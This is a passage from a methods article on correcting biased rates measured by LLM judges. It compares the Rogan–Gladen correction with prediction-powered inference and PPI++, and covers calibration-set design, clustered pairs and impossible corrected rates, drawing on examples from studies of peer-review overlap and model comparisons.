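|---|---|---|---|
| People: similar | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| People: not similar | 3 | 91 | 94 |

Sensitivity is 61/70 = 0.871 and specificity is 91/94 = 0.968, so the corrected rate is θ = (p − 0.032)/0.840, where p is the measured rate. A measured 5% becomes about 2%, and a measured 50% becomes about 56%. Around 20%, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the correction hardly changes the rate.

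For the intervals, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, 10,000 times. Each time they recomputed the measured rate, drew new values of s and c to reflect the limited number of labels, and applied the formula. These are the results for pairs written by different reviewers:

| Pair of reviewers | Pairs | Measured | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two humans | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
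| human and AI | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| two AI models | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer only slightly reduces a panel's variety, but that several AI reviewers would largely repeat one another. They estimate that AI reviewers overlap with each other roughly six times as much as humans do.

The finding that AI reviewers overlap more is solid, but the factor of six is not. Before correction the ratio was about 3.5. The correction left the AI figure alone and nearly halved the human one, since about half of the human matches should be false acceptances. How much it subtracts depends on three errors among 94 labelled pairs. With a few more or fewer, the same measured rates would give very different ratios:

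| False acceptances out of 94 | Two humans | Two AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 23% | 4 |
| 3 (observed) | 3% | 21% | 6 |
| 5 | 1% | 19% | over 20 |
| 6 | below zero | 18% | – |

The difference between the two rates stays at 17 or 18 points throughout, because subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels 1 − c. A researcher in this position can report the difference with much more confidence than the ratio.

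The labels also account for nearly all of the uncertainty about human reviewers. Error in the estimate of c alone gives a margin of about 4 percentage points around 3.4%, which covers almost the whole published interval. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 1,600 labelled pairs of different criticisms instead of 94.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative doesn't use s and c at all. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's net error on the labelled pairs and subtracts it from the measured rate:

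corrected rate = judge's rate on new pairs − (judge's rate − people's rate, both on labelled pairs).

On the 200 invented pairs, the net error is 56% − 60% = −4 points. Subtracting −4 points from the 56% measured on the 1,000 new pairs gives 60%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

corrected rate = people's rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on new pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs).

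With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The researcher picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example the best λ is 0.69. If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 56% | ±3.1 points |
| 200 labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
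| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | ±5.7 |
| prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±4.4 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has higher variance than prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge that beats chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance. In the paper's simulations, all the corrections removed most of the bias, but Rogan–Gladen left noticeably more of it with only about 20 labels. With s = c = 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

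They also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a rate between 0 and 1. But these judges had to predict which response a person would prefer, and their J was only between 0.14 and 0.46. A judge that compares short factual answers should have a much higher J, and the gap between the methods would then be closer to the one in the table.

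The gains from prediction-powered inference can be small. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a judge whose measured rate was off by about 13 points. The corrected intervals still contained the true value as often as they should, and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from labels alone. Matching that width without the judge would take about 40% to 55% more labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that when judges tracked human ratings only weakly, giving their ratings full weight (λ = 1) could make the estimate up to 1.8 times as variable as one from labels alone. Tuning the weight prevented this, but the result was barely better than using labels alone.

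The comparison so far favours PPI++, but it assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under study. Many calibration sets aren't, because people often collect equal numbers of matching and differing pairs or reuse an old set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference is biased on such sets, whereas Rogan–Gladen is not, provided s and c stay the same. This is because the judge's net error depends on the mix of pairs, while s and c each describe one kind of pair.

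The reviewer study shows how large this bias can be. Similar pairs make up 43% of its calibration set but only a few percent of the human–human pairs. On the calibration set, the judge found 64 similar pairs and people found 70, so the judge's rate was 3.7 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would therefore have raised the human–human rate from 6.0% to 9.7%, even though correcting for false acceptances should lower it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues needed either the Rogan–Gladen correction or a different calibration set.

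### Error rates that change with the model, topic or pair

The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates a different mix only if s and c are the same wherever the researcher applies them, and often they are not. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had a judge decide whether a recommended title and a catalogue entry named the same item. The judge was wrong on 2.3% of labelled films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. A single pooled error rate would have been badly wrong for at least two of the three.

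Differences between models do more harm, because correcting two models with one shared calibration set can increase the bias in their comparison. If both models are corrected with the same s and c, the corrected gap between them is the measured gap divided by J, so a gap in the wrong direction grows. In the earlier example, unequal sensitivity put model B 2.1 points ahead of model A, although A was really 2 points better. Correcting both with B's error rates gives 75.7% for A and 78% for B, which widens B's false lead to 2.3 points. Correcting A with its own error rates recovers its 2-point lead.

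Fiedler found the same thing on a much larger scale when correcting the comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. These are Gemma's estimated leads, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −3.7 |
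| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

With shared labels, the biology interval ran from −49 to −19, which would have made a reader confident that the wrong model had a large lead. With separate labels, the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model led. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval of +6 to +24 was entirely above the true lead. No correction makes the comparison reliable when the judge is this poor. PPI++ also can't reduce the number of labels needed by reusing those from another model, because Fiedler proves that it then becomes Rogan–Gladen.

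Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with intervals. That is sensible, but an interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet sharing still gave a false lead of 9 points.

The correction also depends on how close in meaning the calibration pairs are. In the reviewer study, 27 of the 94 "not similar" calibration pairs (29%) were different complaints about the same part of a paper, which are presumably the easiest to confuse. By the study's figures, such pairs make up only about 9% of the dissimilar human–human pairs. If all three false acceptances fell among those 27, the judge would wrongly accept 11% of same-part pairs and no others. Its specificity on human–human pairs would then be 0.99 instead of 0.968, and the corrected overlap between humans would be 5.8%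 instead of 3.4%. The ratio of AI to human overlap would drop from six to under four.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration set also contained no pairs in which people wrote both criticisms. They had to assume that the error rates measured on pairs with at least one AI criticism also hold for these pairs, although people write less uniformly than AI models.

### Small denominators and impossible rates

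The correction divides by J, so it greatly magnifies errors when the judge is near chance level. An error of 1 point in the measured rate becomes 1.2 points with J = 0.85 and 10 points with J = 0.1. At J = 0 the judge returns "same" equally often for matching and differing pairs, so the measured rate carries no information about the true one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists s > 1 − c as a condition for using the estimator. PPI++ is less affected by a weak judge, because λ shrinks towards zero along with J and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels.

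Corrected rates can also be impossible even when J is large. The formula gives a negative share of matches whenever p is below 1 − c, and a share above 100% whenever p is above s. The corrected disagreement rate can therefore be negative when two models are similar. If s is 0.95 and the measured disagreement rate is 4%, the corrected rate is −1.1%. Either the estimate of s is too low for these pairs, or the judge happened to make few errors on this sample.

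Ravikumar had only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue, far too few to estimate how often the judge accepts a film that isn't there. Three of the four corrected rates of missing films fell below zero, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues set negative values to zero, which is why the interval for human reviewers starts at exactly 0.0%. A zero produced this way means that false acceptances alone could explain every match the judge reported, not that reviewers never agree.

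Correction cannot recover missed defects when the measured rate is zero, because there is nothing to scale up. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic check on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 conversations, in which people found 23 distinct defects. Even if such a check did flag some cases, the corrected rate would depend on its specificity, which nobody had measured. If it flagged 10% of cases and caught only 20% of real defects, the corrected rate would be 50% with a specificity of 1 but 33% with a specificity of 0.95.

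Zhang and colleagues also warn that the sensitivity must refer to the same unit as the rate. Their sensitivity was for recurring types of defect, not single cases, so they treat the corrected figures as rough. The same problem arises when a study counts answers that match at least one other answer. In the reviewer study, the judge compares an AI criticism with about 26 criticisms from a paper's human reviewers. If the AI criticism matches none of them and the judge's errors are independent, a specificity of 0.968 per pair still leaves a 57% chance of at least one false match. Correcting the share of AI criticisms that no human raised, which the study puts at 26%, therefore requires error rates for whole criticisms, not just for pairs.

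### Pairs that share an answer

The variance formula assumes that the pairs are independent. But each of 20 answers to one question appears in 19 pairs, so if the judge doesn't recognise one pen name, up to 19 verdicts can be wrong together. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between AI agents and lists established remedies, including resampling the members instead of the pairs and using variance formulas that account for shared members.

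The right unit depends on the claim. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a large set of questions can give a quite precise estimate of the average disagreement among those ten. For a claim about models in general, however, the sample size is ten.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues resampled whole papers, so all the pairs that share a criticism stayed together. If they had treated the 19,901 human–human pairs as independent and s and c as known, the margin would have been about 0.4 points. But they treated the 164 calibration pairs as independent, although these came from only 32 papers and reused some criticisms, so the published intervals are probably a little too narrow.

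Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) applied it to television news, where items within a group resemble one another. The 95% intervals from standard PPI++ contained the true value less than 60% of the time. A version that accounts for the groups can reach 95%. Answers to benchmark questions are naturally grouped by question.

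### Drawing a calibration set for disagreement

A calibration set made only of predictions and reference answers can't correct a disagreement rate, because it gives the values of s and c for reference verdicts, and these values can be different for pair verdicts. A study that reports both accuracy and disagreement needs human labels for both kinds of verdict, on answers from each model it compares.

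The easiest method is to have people label whole triads. A person sees the question, the reference answer and both predictions, and sorts the three answers into groups by meaning. This single decision gives labels for all three pairs, and the labels can't contradict one another. If a question has several right answers, the person also has to mark which predictions are correct. Triads also show which of the judge's errors occur together, such as the double rejections that create false shared errors. Separate samples of reference pairs and prediction pairs can't show this. Because the three labels aren't independent, the researcher should resample questions when computing confidence intervals.

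Pairs of wrong answers need to be oversampled. The two accurate models from the discussion of shared errors were both wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, so a random sample of 200 questions would include only about ten of those. The judge had rejected both answers on 67 questions, 17 of them wrongly. Labelling all 67 would take a few hours and remove those 17 from the count. A smaller sample of the remaining questions would then show how often the judge accepts near misses.

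Oversampling requires weighting. Suppose a judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.98 calls 143 of 1,000 pairs "different" and 857 "same", and people label 100 of each. They will find that about 31 of the 100 "different" pairs really match, and almost none of the "same" pairs really differ. Computing sensitivity straight from these 200 labels gives 0.76, because the sample contains far too many rejected pairs. Weighting each group by its true size avoids the problem:

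D = 0.143 × 0.69 + 0.857 × 0.00 ≈ 10%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) corrects its match rates in this way, separately for each setting and method. The design is also efficient. It estimates D for these 1,000 questions to within about 1.5 points, while Rogan–Gladen with 100 matching and 100 differing pairs would leave a margin of about 4 points, however many pairs the judge compared. But the weights and proportions apply only to this pair of models.

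A second judge can show where human labels are most useful. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, two judges marked 3,000 responses. One of the researchers labelled all 252 cases on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed. The main judge matched the human labels on 91.4% of cases when each group was weighted by its share of the responses, compared with about 77% if the groups had been weighted equally. For pairwise rates, *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) develops the theory of choosing the most informative labels while keeping the interval valid.

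If labels can be chosen by their true type, most should go to the type that dominates the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends starting with about ten labels of each type, then aiming for a ratio of

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − c)/(1 − s)).

If two models have a measured disagreement rate of 14.3%, p is 0.857. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.98, the ratio is then about 0.1, so about 180 of 200 labels should go to pairs that mean the same. This reduces the margin of error on D from about 4 percentage points to 3.

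Testing whether the order of the answers affects the judge requires no extra human labels, because the researcher can run the judge on each labelled pair in both orders. Suppose s is 0.97 when model A's answer comes first and 0.91 when model B's does. A study that always puts A first should use 0.97 in the correction, and one that randomises the order should use 0.94.

How the researcher finds the pairs can hide errors too. In an early round, Ravikumar took candidate matches from the matching program he was testing. The annotator never saw any match the program had missed, so the program's measured sensitivity was exactly 1. He discarded those labels and built a separate search. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found their 70 similar pairs by hand, which may have favoured obvious matches. If so, the judge's true sensitivity is below 0.871 and the real overlap is somewhat higher than they report.

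Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. More than one person should label at least part of the set. When two people independently checked 80 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, they agreed on 90% of them, but one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. For a rare category, that much human disagreement can change the corrected rate more than the judge's errors do.
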